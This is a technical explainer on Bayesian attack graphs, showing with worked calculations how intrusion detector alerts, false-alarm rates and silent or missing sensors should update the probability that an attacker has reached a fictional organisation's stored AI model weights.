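# Updating the probability of network compromise from imperfect intrusion alerts

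## Attack graphs, detectors and the example network

A Bayesian attack graph is a diagram of the ways into a computer network, with a probability for each point that an intruder might reach. Each node stands for an event that is either true or false, such as "an attacker controls this laptop", and its probability depends on the nodes before it. Security teams can use the graph to find weak spots before an attack or, during one, to estimate the attacker's progress from intrusion detectors' alerts.

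Live use is the harder of the two, because detectors miss real attacks and raise false alarms. An alert is therefore evidence of a break-in but not proof, and the absence of an alert is some evidence that no break-in has occurred. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each of these observations should change the probability of a break-in.

### From attack graph to Bayesian attack graph

Intruders rarely reach their target directly. In an example from *Using Bayesian Networks for Cyber Security Analysis* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2010), the attacker first exploits a flaw in a company's web server. From there the attacker alters files on a file server, hides a malicious program among them, and waits for somebody at a workstation to run it. An attack graph is a diagram of all such routes through a network, showing what each step requires and what the attacker gains from it. The step onto the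 file server, for instance, requires that the attacker controls the web server, that the web server can contact the file server, and that the file server shares a folder with the web server.

In a plain attack graph, a step happens whenever its requirements hold. Xie and colleagues object that a defender who suspects a break-in at the web server cannot conclude much about the file server, because the attacker may not have tried the next step or may have failed.

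A Bayesian network can express that doubt. It consists of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which lists its probability for every combination of its parents' states, where its parents are the variables with arrows pointing directly to it. A Bayesian attack graph is an attack graph turned into such a network. Xie and colleagues give the file-server step a probability of 0.8 when all three requirements hold and 0 otherwise.

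Small tables of this kind need far less storage than a single table for the whole network. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015) calculate in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* that such a table, covering every combination of states of 40 nodes, would fill 8,192 gigabytes.

The ban on loops is a limitation, since real attackers sometimes return to earlier machines. The usual defence assumes that attackers never lose a privilege once they have it, so returning to a machine gains them nothing. *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment*, a 2016 paper, reasonably objects that deleting paths to break loops also removes moves an attacker could make. The example network below has no loops.

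Some steps have several alternative causes, any one of which is enough. The common choice for these is the noisy-OR. Each cause that is present gets its own independent chance of bringing about the effect, and the effect fails to occur only if every one of them fails. For causes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray, in *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*, write the result as

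P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

with one factor for each cause that is present. Two routes with chances of 0.3 and 0.2 therefore give 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. Simple addition would give 0.5, which counts twice the cases where both routes work. The rule also spares the modeller a lot of guessing: ten causes need ten numbers, where a full table would have 1,024 rows.

Many researchers take those numbers from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public scheme for rating software flaws. Xie and colleagues, for example, give an exploit a 25% chance of success if the scheme rates its complexity as high, 75% if medium and 85% if low. Muñoz-González and colleagues concede that the scores measure a flaw's impact rather than the chance of exploiting it, and that people use them because they have nothing better.

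### What could happen and what has happened

Before an attack, a planner wants to know what could happen, meaning how likely each step is to succeed if an attacker tries it. During operations, the defender wants to know what has happened, which also depends on whether anybody is attacking at all. Xie and colleagues compare this to an open door, which nobody comes through until an intruder walks up to it.

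Their remedy is to give each important step an extra parent node that is true only if an attacker is actually attempting that step. They keep it separate so that the defender can update the probability of an attempt without changing the probability that it would succeed. If the same kind of attack turns up elsewhere in the network, the defender should think an attempt more likely here too, but has learned nothing about whether it would work. With a single figure of 0.8 covering both, the defender couldn't cleanly make that adjustment.

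Muñoz-González and colleagues come close to the opposite view. They fix the attacker's starting node at probability 1 because they take it to represent only the attacker's control of the attacker's own machine. To show what goes wrong otherwise, they set it to 0.7 in a graph of seven nodes and suppose that forensic evidence confirms a compromise at one of them. The probabilities of all the other nodes then rise, including one on a separate route with no new evidence, which they call misleading.

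The rise is misleading only if one reads it as a sign that the attacker took that other route. A defender who was unsure whether an attacker existed now knows that one does, so every route has become more dangerous. A live assessment has to account for doubt about the attacker's presence, and the example network does so through the probabilities of the two entry points.

### The example network

The example network belongs to a fictional organisation that stores the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers learned in training and needed to run a copy of the model. All the probabilities and error rates that follow are invented for illustration. They do not describe any real organisation or product and are not suitable for reuse as estimates.

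The network has four events, and each means "at some time this month".

| Event | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| L | An attacker controls an engineer's laptop | 0.05 |
| V | An attacker controls the internet-facing inference server, which runs the model for outside users | 0.02 |
| C | An attacker controls an account on the computing cluster | Noisy-OR of L (0.3) and V (0.2) |
| W | An attacker has gained the ability to read the weights in the weight store | 0.4 if C is true, otherwise 0 |

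Arrows run from L and V to C, and from C to W. When W is true, the weight store counts as "reached", whether or not the attacker has copied anything from it.

The figures on L and V are prior probabilities, which measure how likely each event is before anyone looks at this month's alerts. A posterior probability measures the same thing after taking a given piece of evidence into account. The priors for C and W are calculated from the other figures. For C, the calculation sums over the four possible combinations of its parents' states, and the example treats the parents as independent.

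| L | V | Chance of this combination | Chance of C, given it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 | 0.44 | 0.00044 |
| true | false | 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049 | 0.30 | 0.01470 |
| false | true | 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 | 0.20 | 0.00380 |
| false | false | 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.01894, so the prior for C is 1.894%. More than three quarters of that comes from months in which the attacker holds only the laptop. The weight store is one step beyond C, so its prior is 0.4 × 0.01894 = 0.007576, or about 0.76%, roughly one month in 132.

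A planner using the same diagram would assume that an attacker already holds both the laptop and the server. The probability of C then becomes 0.44, and that of W becomes 0.4 × 0.44 = 17.6%. The figure for W is more than twenty times the live one, but the two are consistent because the planner assumes the break-in whose probability the live assessment estimates.

The example makes three simplifications. Each number on an arrow combines the chance that the attacker attempts the step with the chance that it works, which Xie and colleagues advise against. The example also treats L and V as independent, although an attacker who targets the laptop may well target the server in the same month. Finally, the zero in the last row of the first table rules out any way to the weights that bypasses the cluster account, such as a dishonest storage administrator. Poolsappasit and colleagues suggest replacing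 such zeros with small positive values to allow for unforeseen attacks, but the example keeps them so that a reader can check every result by hand.

### Detectors and their two error rates

An intrusion detection system watches computers or network traffic for signs of malicious activity. *SoK* (Agiollo, Lazzeretti and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that combines these systems with attack graphs, distinguishes those that match activity against the signatures of known attacks from those that flag departures from normal behaviour. Some systems monitor the traffic of many machines from a point in the network, while others run on one machine and monitor it in more detail, and both kinds make mistakes.

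Two numbers describe how reliable a detector is. The detection rate is the probability that it alerts in a stated period if the event it is designed to detect occurs. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it alerts in the same period if the event does not occur. In the example, the period is again a month, and one or more alerts from a detector in that month count as a single observation that it alerted.

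| Detector | Event | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of an alert | Likelihood ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | L | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.8 / 0.05 = 16 | 0.2 / 0.95 = 0.21 |
| Cluster | C | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.7 / 0.02 = 35 | 0.3 / 0.98 = 0.31 |
| Storage | W | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.6 / 0.01 = 60 | 0.4 / 0.99 = 0.40 |

No detector monitors the inference server. The last two columns give likelihood ratios, which are how many times more probable the observation is if the event occurred than if it did not. An observation with a ratio above 1 is evidence for the event, and one with a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. Of the three detectors, the storage detector provides the strongest evidence of an intrusion when it raises an alert. Its silence is the weakest evidence against one, because it misses four intrusions in ten.

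The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. In 1,000 months of running the laptop detector, an attacker controls the laptop in 50 months on average, and the detector alerts in 40 of them. It also alerts in an average of 47.5 of the other 950 months. About 54% of the months with an alert are therefore false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%, because months without an attacker are much more common than months with one.

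Specialists make this mistake too. *Secure Configuration of Intrusion Detection Sensors for Dynamic Enterprise-Class Distributed Systems* (Modelo-Howard, 2013) correctly sets up the detector's table with the probability of an alert given the attack, but one passage uses "false positive" for the probability that there was no attack given an alert. In the laptop example, that would mean entering 54% where 5% belongs.

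### Bayes' rule in odds form

Counting months gives the right answer for one detector and quickly becomes clumsy with several. Odds are more convenient. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not occur, so a probability of 0.05 corresponds to odds of 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19. In these terms Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

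An alert from the laptop detector multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 19 by 16, giving odds of 16 to 19. The corresponding probability is 16 / (16 + 19) = 45.7%, which matches the count above, where 40 of 87.5 alerts were genuine. If the detector raises no alert all month, the multiplier is 0.21 and the probability that an attacker controlled the laptop drops from 5% to about 1.1%.

So after one alert from a detector that catches 80% of compromises, the laptop is still more likely to be clean than compromised. The rule multiplies the prior odds, which depend only on what the defender believed beforehand, by the likelihood ratio, which depends only on the detector. Two analysts who disagree about how often laptops are compromised can therefore still agree that the alert multiplies the odds by 16.

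### How attack graphs acquired probabilities and noisy detectors

Attack graphs carried probabilities as early as 1998, when Phillips and Swiler described a planning tool in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*. The tool would build the graph from a library of known attack steps, a description of the network and a profile of the attacker. Each edge could carry a probability of success, and a standard shortest-path algorithm would then find the routes most likely to succeed. Phillips and Swiler saw intrusion detection as a separate, complementary activity.

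The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes ADEPTS, a system introduced by Wu and colleagues in 2003 that linked alerts to the nodes of a graph of intrusion goals. For each goal, ADEPTS computed a confidence value that the attacker had achieved it, and used that value to choose an automatic response.

The name "Bayesian attack graph" comes from Liu and Man's *Network vulnerability assessment using Bayesian networks* (2005). Muñoz-González and colleagues credit Liu and Man with the first use of Bayesian networks for attack graphs, though Poolsappasit and colleagues describe a 2004 method by Dantu and others that applied Bayesian reasoning to attack graphs. Much of the later work in the 2000s, such as Frigault and Wang (2008), measured the risk built into a network before deployment.

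In the same year, *Determining Placement of Intrusion Detectors for a Distributed Application*, by Modelo-Howard, Bagchi and Lebanon, introduced noisy detectors. It added a visible node for each detector beside the hidden nodes for attack steps, with a table for the detector's hits and false alarms. The aim was to plan where to install detectors. Xie and colleagues applied the idea to live assessment in 2010, with an illustrative sensor that has a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05.

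Later work did not always model detector error. Poolsappasit and colleagues (2012) treat a detected incident as certain. In their small example, a confirmed break-in at a file-transfer server raises the probability of one of its two possible causes from 0.49 to 0.81. Muñoz-González and colleagues assume in their main model that detectors can miss attacks but never raise false alarms, or that somebody has already investigated and discarded the false ones. They propose an extension to account for detector error. *Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* (2026), which applies a Bayesian attack graph to a network of sensing agents, also allows for missed attacks but assumes there are no false alarms.

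Assuming a false-alarm rate of zero makes the likelihood ratio of an alert infinite, so a single alert from the laptop detector would prove the compromise. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probability of compromise after the same alert is 45.7%. The assumption is defensible if analysts check every alert before it enters the graph, but it is wrong for raw alerts.

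## How a detector is attached to the graph

The easiest way to enter an alert into a Bayesian attack graph is to set the node for the event it indicates to true, as Poolsappasit and colleagues do with a detected incident. *BSAGIoT* (2025), a Bayesian graph for networks of internet-connected devices, still assigns a probability of 1 to a node with evidence of an exploit and 0 to a node with evidence that it remains unexploited.

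Suppose the cluster detector in the example network raises an alert, and set the other detectors aside. The prior odds of C are 0.01894 / 0.98106 = 0.0193. Multiplying them by the detector's likelihood ratio of 35 gives posterior odds of 0.676, or a probability of 40.3%. The probability of W, the event that an attacker has reached the weight store, is then 0.4 × 40.3% = 16.1%. Treating the alert as proof would raise C to 100% and W to 40%, much higher than the likelihood ratio supports.

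A probability of 1 is also hard to revise, because it means infinite odds, which no finite likelihood ratio can reduce. If other detectors later suggest a false alarm, their evidence has no effect on C until somebody deletes the original alert from the graph.

A sensor node avoids both problems. It is a separate node for the detector's report, with an arrow from the hidden event. Its table holds the two error rates and their complements.

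| State of C | Cluster detector alerts | Cluster detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| true | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| false | 0.02 | 0.98 |

When the alert arrives, the defender sets the sensor node to "alert" and does not set C. The defender knows that the detector alerted but is still uncertain about C, so Bayes' rule is used to update its probability. If the arrow ran from the sensor node to C instead, C's table would have to give the probability of compromise given an alert, and the defender would have to rewrite it whenever the prior changed.

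### Three designs

Published designs attach the sensor to different hidden events. Xie and colleagues attach sensors both to the extra parent node for an attacker's attempt, which they call an attack action node, and to any hidden state that a detector can observe imperfectly, such as altered files on a server. They call the pair of nodes for the actual state and its observation a local observation model.

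Both kinds appear in Xie and colleagues' file-server example. Snort, which inspects network traffic, can recognise the packet that carries the exploit, so its alert is evidence of an attempt. Tripwire, which checks whether files have changed, provides evidence that the attempt had an effect. Xie and colleagues assume that another program has already combined related low-level alerts, so each sensor node represents that combined output, and the error rates in the table have to describe it rather than the raw alerts.

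*Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* attaches each sensor to an attack step, a node whose two states are "succeeded" and "failed". By default, the miss rate is 0.01 and the false-alarm rate is 0.05, so an alert multiplies the odds that the step succeeded by 0.99 / 0.05 = 19.8. "Failed" covers both unsuccessful attempts and steps that nobody tried, so an alert that correctly detects an unsuccessful attempt counts as a false alarm.

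Kim and Dán, in *Dynamic Alert Prioritization for Real-time Situational Awareness* (2025), deal with a complication that the other designs leave out, which is that several different exploits can set off the same alert. For a given alert in a given period, they write

P(no alert) = (1 − f)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

where f is the false-alarm rate and there is one detection rate d for each exploit that the attacker attempts and that can trigger this alert. The formula is the noisy-OR again, with a false alarm as one more independent cause.

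An alert for unusual logins to the computing cluster might have a false-alarm rate of 0.02. Its detection rate might be 0.6 for an attacker who logs in from the laptop with a stolen key and 0.5 for one who breaks in from the inference server.

| Exploits attempted | P(no alert) | P(alert) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.020 |
| From the laptop | 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.392 | 0.608 |
| From the server | 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.490 | 0.510 |
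| Both | 0.98 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.196 | 0.804 |

The detection rate in this formula includes only alerts that the exploit itself sets off. The chance of an alert after the laptop exploit is 0.608 rather than 0.6 because an unrelated false alarm sometimes occurs when the detector misses the attack. A team that measures how often the detector alerts during real attacks will get 0.608 and should convert it to 0.6 before using the formula. The difference is trivial here but grows with the false-alarm rate.

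This flexibility requires more computation because the defender does not know which exploits the attacker attempted, so the update has to sum over every possible set of them. Ten available exploits make 1,024 sets. *ADAPTD* (Kim, Zhu and Dán, 2026) describes a successor model that ties the chance of a genuine alert to the attacker's current state, such as scanning for vulnerable machines in one part of the network. The attacker occupies one state at a time, so an alert has at most one malicious cause and the update no longer needs to sum over sets. However, the model cannot represent an attacker who works from the laptop and the server at once.

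Kim and Dán also attach the human analyst to the graph. An analyst who investigates an alert either confirms or clears it, and in their model the verdict is wrong with a fixed probability. The laptop detector's alert raised the probability of compromise from 5% to 45.7%. If an analyst who errs in one case out of ten confirms that alert, the odds are multiplied by about 8.9 and the probability rises to 88%. If the analyst clears it, the probability falls to 9.4%, still nearly twice the prior.

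### Attempts and successes

What triggers a sensor determines whether it belongs on the attempt or on the success. A traffic monitor that matches an exploit's signature responds when somebody sends the exploit, even if the target has already been patched, so it belongs on the attempt. Agiollo and colleagues list inconsistent alert semantics among the obstacles to combining attack graphs with intrusion detection. One form this can take is that some alerts indicate an attempt and others a success.

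In one example, an attacker has a 5% probability of attempting a step in a given month, and 30% of attempts succeed, so the prior probability of success is 1.5%. A detector that responds to attempts has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, which give a likelihood ratio of 16. After an alert, the probability of an attempt is 45.7%. The alert does not indicate whether the attempt succeeded, so the probability of success is 0.3 × 45.7% = 13.7%.

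Now suppose the modeller attaches the same sensor, with the same two rates, to the success. The prior odds of success are 0.015 / 0.985 = 0.0152. Multiplying by 16 gives 0.244, or a probability of 19.6%, which is too high by more than two fifths.

Attaching a detector wrongly causes a larger error when the detector is better. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, an alert makes an attempt almost certain, so the correct probability of success approaches its ceiling of 30%, whereas the wrongly attached detector gives 94%.

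It is possible to attach the sensor to success and still get the right answer, but the false-alarm rate must then include detected attempts that failed. In the example, the detector alerts in 80% of the months with a failed attempt and 5% of the months with no attempt. Together these make

(0.035 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.985 = 7.7%

of all months without a success. Entering 7.7% in place of 5% brings the answer back to 13.7%.

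A serious drawback of the corrected false-alarm rate is that it depends on the threat level. If attackers start attempting the step in 20% of months, the rate rises to 16.2%, although the detector has not changed. The rate is therefore no longer a property of the detector, and analysts who disagree about the prior can no longer agree on the likelihood ratio. The default rate of 0.05 in *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* has the same drawback.

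Xie and colleagues use separate nodes for the attempt and its effect, which keeps each table stable. It also allows one sensor to detect the attempt and another to detect the effect. Suppose that, after the attempt alert, a second detector monitors for the step's effect, with the same error rates as the cluster detector. If it also alerts, the probability of success rises from 13.7% to 85%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 4.6%, and the most likely explanations are that the attempt failed or that the first alert was a false alarm.

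In the example network, all three detectors respond when the attacker actually controls a machine or account, or can read the weights, so they belong on L, C and W. A mail filter that flags phishing messages sent to the engineer would need a separate node for the attempt instead of being attached to L.

### Detectors that report a confidence

Some detectors attach a degree of confidence to an alert. Suppose a new detector reports 80% confidence that an attacker controls the cluster account. If the defender takes this as the final probability of C, W becomes 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%. If the defender instead takes it as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, the odds of C rise from 0.0193 to 0.077. C is then 7.2% and W is 2.9%, about one eleventh of the 32% above.

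Each reading corresponds to an established rule. Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, takes the new probability of one event as given and adjusts everything else to fit, keeping the other events' probabilities given that event as they were:

new P(W) = 0.8 × P(W given C) + 0.2 × P(W given not C)

Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence adds an imaginary sensor node to C and specifies only its likelihood ratio. The prior on C is then updated as usual. Chan and Darwiche (2003) analyse Pearl's method and Jeffrey's rule together in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*. In a later passage, quoted by Jacobs (2018) in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, they say the two differ in what the reporter has to specify. Jeffrey's rule needs the belief that results from accepting the evidence, which depends partly on earlier beliefs, whereas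 Pearl's method needs only the strength of the evidence.

A report of "50% confident" has a likelihood ratio of 1 under virtual evidence, so it leaves the probability of C at 1.9%, whereas Jeffrey's rule raises that probability to 50%.

Jacobs also points out that the order of the reports can change the result under Jeffrey's rule but not under Pearl's, which matters for a stream of alerts. If one detector reports 80% for C and another reports 60%, Jeffrey's rule leaves C at whichever figure came last. If the detectors err independently, Pearl's virtual evidence multiplies the odds by 4 × 1.5 = 6 in either order, which gives 10.4%.

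Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, advise choosing the update method according to what the report states. They recommend Jeffrey's rule if it gives a probability distribution for the event, and virtual evidence if it states how much better one possibility explains the evidence than another. They add that a distribution supplied from outside can be inconsistent with the existing model, in which case it may be better to revise the model or get better data.

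For intrusion alerts, Jeffrey's rule is right only if the 80% already reflects everything in the graph, including how rare compromises are. That might be true of an experienced investigator's estimate at the end of an inquiry, but it isn't true of the output of a detector that examines one machine's logs.

An 80% output does not automatically justify virtual evidence with a ratio of 4 either. A detector trained on examples may give a sound final probability for a world that resembles its training data. If half of the training examples were attacks, the prior odds were 1 and the ratio is 4. If only one in ten were attacks, the prior odds were 1 to 9, so reaching 80% required evidence with a ratio of 36, which would put C at 41% in the example network.

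*Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* lets the operator set a machine's node to the probability of compromise reported by a detector on that machine. This is Jeffrey's rule, and it has the weakness just described. If the detector reports only "compromised" or "healthy", the node is fixed to that state. The model therefore treats some detectors' output as proof, even though it has sensor nodes for others.

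For detectors on attack steps, the advice is to set the sensor node's "alert" state to the reported confidence. Applied literally to the cluster detector, an 80% confidence gives a mixture of the two possible updates:

0.8 × 40.3% + 0.2 × 0.6% = 32.4%

where 0.6% is the probability of C after silence. Jacobs has a medical example of the same form, in which a disease has a prior of 1% and somebody reads the test result in the dark, with 80% certainty that it is positive. Jeffrey's rule gives a 12% probability of disease and Pearl's method gives 3%.

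| How the defender enters the report | C | W |
|---|---|---|
| Final probability of 0.8 for C | 80% | 32% |
| Ordinary alert, ignoring the confidence | 40.3% | 16.1% |
| Final probability of 0.8 for the sensor's "alert" state | 32.4% | 13.0% |
| Likelihood ratio of 4 for C | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Likelihood ratio of 4 for the sensor's "alert" state | 5.3% | 2.1% |

The advice wrongly treats a detector's confidence that an attack occurred as uncertainty about whether the detector alerted. In Jacobs's example, there is real uncertainty about what the test showed, but a security team can read in the log that the detector alerted. The advice also discounts the evidence twice. The rates of 0.7 and 0.02 already cover low-confidence and high-confidence alerts together, so a typical alert should carry the full ratio of 35. Under the advice, only an alert with 100% confidence does. The paper's scenarios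 use alerts with no confidence attached, so they do not test the advice.

A sounder method is to give the sensor node more than two states. Suppose that the cluster detector's alerts fall into two bands.

| Report | P(report) if C is true | P(report) if C is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence alert | 0.50 | 0.004 | 125 |
| Low-confidence alert | 0.20 | 0.016 | 12.5 |
| Silence | 0.30 | 0.980 | 0.31 |

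The rates of the two kinds of alert still add up to the original 0.7 and 0.02. A high-confidence alert raises the probability of C to 71%, and a low-confidence one raises it to 19%. The detector's own percentage serves only to sort the alerts into bands, and the calculation uses how often each band occurs with and without an attack.

### Counting alerts

The number of alerts can also be informative. The example network treats one alert in a month the same as fifty, which is simple but discards information. A count model compares the probability of the observed number of alerts during an intrusion with its probability otherwise.

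*A Time-to-Compromise Model of IDS Alerts and Login Attempts*, a short technical note, provides numbers for a worked example. It assumes that the number of alerts per period follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with a mean of 3 during an intrusion and 1 otherwise. The note estimates the probability of intrusion differently, but its two distributions give a likelihood ratio of 3ⁿ × e⁻² for n alerts, where e is about 2.718.

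| Alerts in the period | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 33 |

A single alert is evidence against an intrusion here, because an intrusion would usually have produced more. If the defender records only whether there was at least one alert, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.63 = 1.5 however many there were. This is too high for one alert and much too low for five.

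Real alerts often come in bursts because one action can trigger several rules, so the Poisson model overstates how strongly a high count indicates an intrusion. Using measured distributions avoids the Poisson assumption. *CSLE* (2026), which describes a software platform for automated network defence, uses counts of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts in 30-second intervals on a virtual copy of a network. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) treats the same three counts as random variables that depend on whether an intrusion is under way. In the *CSLE* data the distributions with and without an intrusion overlap, though high counts are more common during intrusions.

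How much the two distributions overlap depends on the attacker. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021) collected the same kind of counts for simulated attackers at three skill levels. The novice's alerts were clearly distinct from normal operation, but those of the experienced and expert attackers mostly overlapped with it. Where two distributions coincide, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the count does not change the probability of compromise. If a defender worried about experts used a table built from novices, who trigger many alerts, a quiet month would therefore lower the estimated probability much more than it should.

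These models also have a single hidden state for the whole network, either intrusion or no intrusion. To attach a count to C, the defender would need one distribution of the count for periods when an attacker controls the cluster account and another for periods when no attacker does, including when one is active elsewhere.

### Silent sensors and missing sensors

The absence of an alert is evidence against a breach only if a detector was in place and working. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026), a paper on how companies should contain attacks, starts from a 2% daily probability of a breach and a detector that catches roughly nine breaches in ten. After a day without an alert, the probability falls to 0.21%, whereas it would stay at 2% if there were no detector.

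Software can easily confuse a silent sensor with a missing one, because neither produces an alert. A correct model sets the node of a silent sensor to "no alert" and leaves the node of a missing sensor unset or omits it. *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* makes this distinction, and two of its test scenarios differ only in whether the middle step of an attack had a silent sensor or none. With its default rates, a silent sensor multiplies the odds that the step succeeded by 0.01 / 0.95, or 1/95, while a missing sensor leaves them unchanged.

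The inference server in the example network has no detector, so the lack of an alert from it should not lower the 2% probability that an attacker controls it. If a modeller mistakenly gives every machine a sensor node with the laptop detector's error rates and sets each node to "no alert" by default, that probability falls to 0.43% without any real evidence.

A detector's silence is also weak evidence that the network is clean when an attacker has no reason to do anything detectable. Kim and colleagues include a foothold state for a part of the network that an attacker has compromised and moved on from. A detector there produces no genuine alerts, so we cannot use its silence to distinguish a foothold from a clean network. Using a detection rate measured on active attacks would overstate the evidence that the network is clean.

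An installed detector can stop sending data. The gap should not be recorded as "no alert", since the detector could not have raised one. If outages are unrelated to attacks, the defender can leave the detector out of the update for that period. But intruders sometimes switch detectors off, and then "no data" should have its own row in the table. If the cluster detector goes offline in 2% of the months without an attacker on the cluster account and 10% of the months with one, an outage multiplies the odds of C by 5.

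## How alerts change probabilities across the graph

An alert changes the probability of the event that the detector monitors, which in turn changes the probabilities of that event's possible causes and effects elsewhere in the graph. The table shows these changes for one month in the example network. If a row does not mention a detector, that detector's sensor node is unset.

| Evidence | L (laptop) | V (server) | C (cluster) | W (weights) |
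|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.76% |
| Cluster alert | 34.4% | 10.0% | 40.3% | 16.1% |
| Laptop alert | 45.7% | 2.0% | 14.1% | 5.6% |
| Storage alert | 28.1% | 8.3% | 32.2% | 31.4% |
| Cluster alert, laptop silent | 9.9% | 12.7% | 20.4% | 8.2% |
| Cluster and laptop alerts | 89.3% | 4.0% | 85.1% | 34.1% |
| The same, storage silent | 87.0% | 3.9% | 81.3% | 17.3% |
| The same, storage alert | 98.0% | 4.4% | 99.3% | 96.9% |
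| All three silent | 0.85% | 1.7% | 0.17% | 0.036% |

The calculation assumes that the detectors err independently of each other, given the true state of the network. It covers a single month, so it needs no rule for repeated observations.

### From a cluster alert back to its causes

We find what a cluster alert implies about L and V by multiplying the prior chance of each combination of their states by the chance of an alert in that case. For example, if the attacker holds only the laptop, there is a 0.3 chance that C is true, in which case the detector alerts 70% of the time, and a 0.7 chance that C is false, in which case it raises a false alarm 2% of the time.

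| L | V | Prior chance | Chance of a cluster alert | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.001 | 0.44 × 0.7 + 0.56 × 0.02 = 0.3192 | 0.000319 |
| true | false | 0.049 | 0.30 × 0.7 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.2240 | 0.010976 |
| false | true | 0.019 | 0.20 × 0.7 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.1560 | 0.002964 |
| false | false | 0.931 | 0.0200 | 0.018620 |

The products add up to 0.032879, so the detector alerts in about 3.3% of months. The posterior of each event is the sum of the products in which it is true, divided by this total:

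P(L given the alert) = (0.000319 + 0.010976) / 0.032879 = 34.4%

P(V given the alert) = (0.000319 + 0.002964) / 0.032879 = 10.0%

C and W rise to 40.3% and 16.1%, as in the previous section.

The alert raises the probability that the laptop and the server are compromised, because an attacker on the cluster must have come from one of them. No detector has reported anything about either machine. The laptop's probability is higher because attackers control it more often and are more likely to reach the cluster from it. The most likely explanation is still a false alarm in a month with no attacker at all, since the bottom row of the table accounts for 57% of the total.

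A laptop alert has less effect on W, which is two steps away. It raises L to 45.7%. The chance of C is 0.02 × 0.44 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.3028 if L is true, and 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 if L is false, so

P(C given the alert) = 0.457 × 0.3028 + 0.543 × 0.004 = 14.1%

and W is 0.4 × 14.1% = 5.6%. The probability of V stays at 2%, because the example treats the two entry points as independent and there is no evidence yet from the cluster for them to explain.

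### Explaining away

If both detectors alert, we also multiply each product in the last table by the probability of a laptop alert, which is 0.8 if L is true and 0.05 if L is false.

| L | V | Earlier product | Chance of a laptop alert | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.000319 | 0.8 | 0.000255 |
| true | false | 0.010976 | 0.8 | 0.008781 |
| false | true | 0.002964 | 0.05 | 0.000148 |
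| false | false | 0.018620 | 0.05 | 0.000931 |

The new total is 0.010115. L is true in the top two rows, which make up 89.3% of the total. V is true in the first and third rows, which make up 4.0%. The probability of C is quickest to compute from its odds. The laptop alert has already raised this probability to 14.1%, or odds of 0.164. Multiplying those odds by the cluster detector's likelihood ratio of 35 gives odds of 5.73, or a probability of 85.1%. The probability of W is 0.4 × 85.1% = 34.1%.

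The cluster alert raises the probability of server compromise (V) from 2% to 10.0%, and the laptop alert lowers it to 4.0%, even though the laptop detector doesn't monitor the server. This effect is called explaining away. Either a compromised server or a compromised laptop could explain the cluster alert. The laptop alert makes a compromised laptop more likely, so there is less reason to suspect the server.

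The size of the effect comes from two simpler cases. Given the cluster alert, V would be 2.8% if the defender knew for certain that the attacker held the laptop, and 13.7% if the defender knew that the attacker did not. The actual figure is an average of the two, weighted by the probability of L:

after the cluster alert: 0.344 × 2.8% + 0.656 × 13.7% = 10.0%

after both alerts: 0.893 × 2.8% + 0.107 × 13.7% = 4.0%

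The same average explains why silence from one machine's detector can make another machine more suspect. If the cluster detector alerts and the laptop detector stays silent, L falls to 9.9% and V rises to 12.7%. An investigator should then look at the inference server first, even though it has no detector.

After explaining away, the server's probability of compromise is still 4.0%, twice the prior, and its fall to that level depends on the assumption that L and V are independent. Suppose instead that an attacker who controls the laptop has a 20% chance of controlling the server too, with the overall priors unchanged. The cluster alert then raises the probability of V to 14.6%, and the laptop alert raises it to 24.5%. Evidence of one compromise now makes the other more likely, because the same intruder tends to compromise both machines. A defender who expects determined attackers should therefore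 be careful about ruling out the server.

### Why upstream alerts cannot lift W above 40%

The only arrow into W comes from C, so evidence about the laptop, the server or the cluster account can affect W only by changing the probability of C. Whatever that evidence is,

P(W given the evidence) = 0.4 × P(C given the evidence)

Even if C is certain, the probability of W is 40%. More or better upstream detectors would move the defender's estimate closer to 40% but not above it, because none of them detects whether the attacker took the last step.

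The ceiling also exists because the example graph has no node for attacker skill. In reality, the pattern of upstream alerts might indicate an unusually skilled attacker, whose chance of taking the last step is higher than 0.4.

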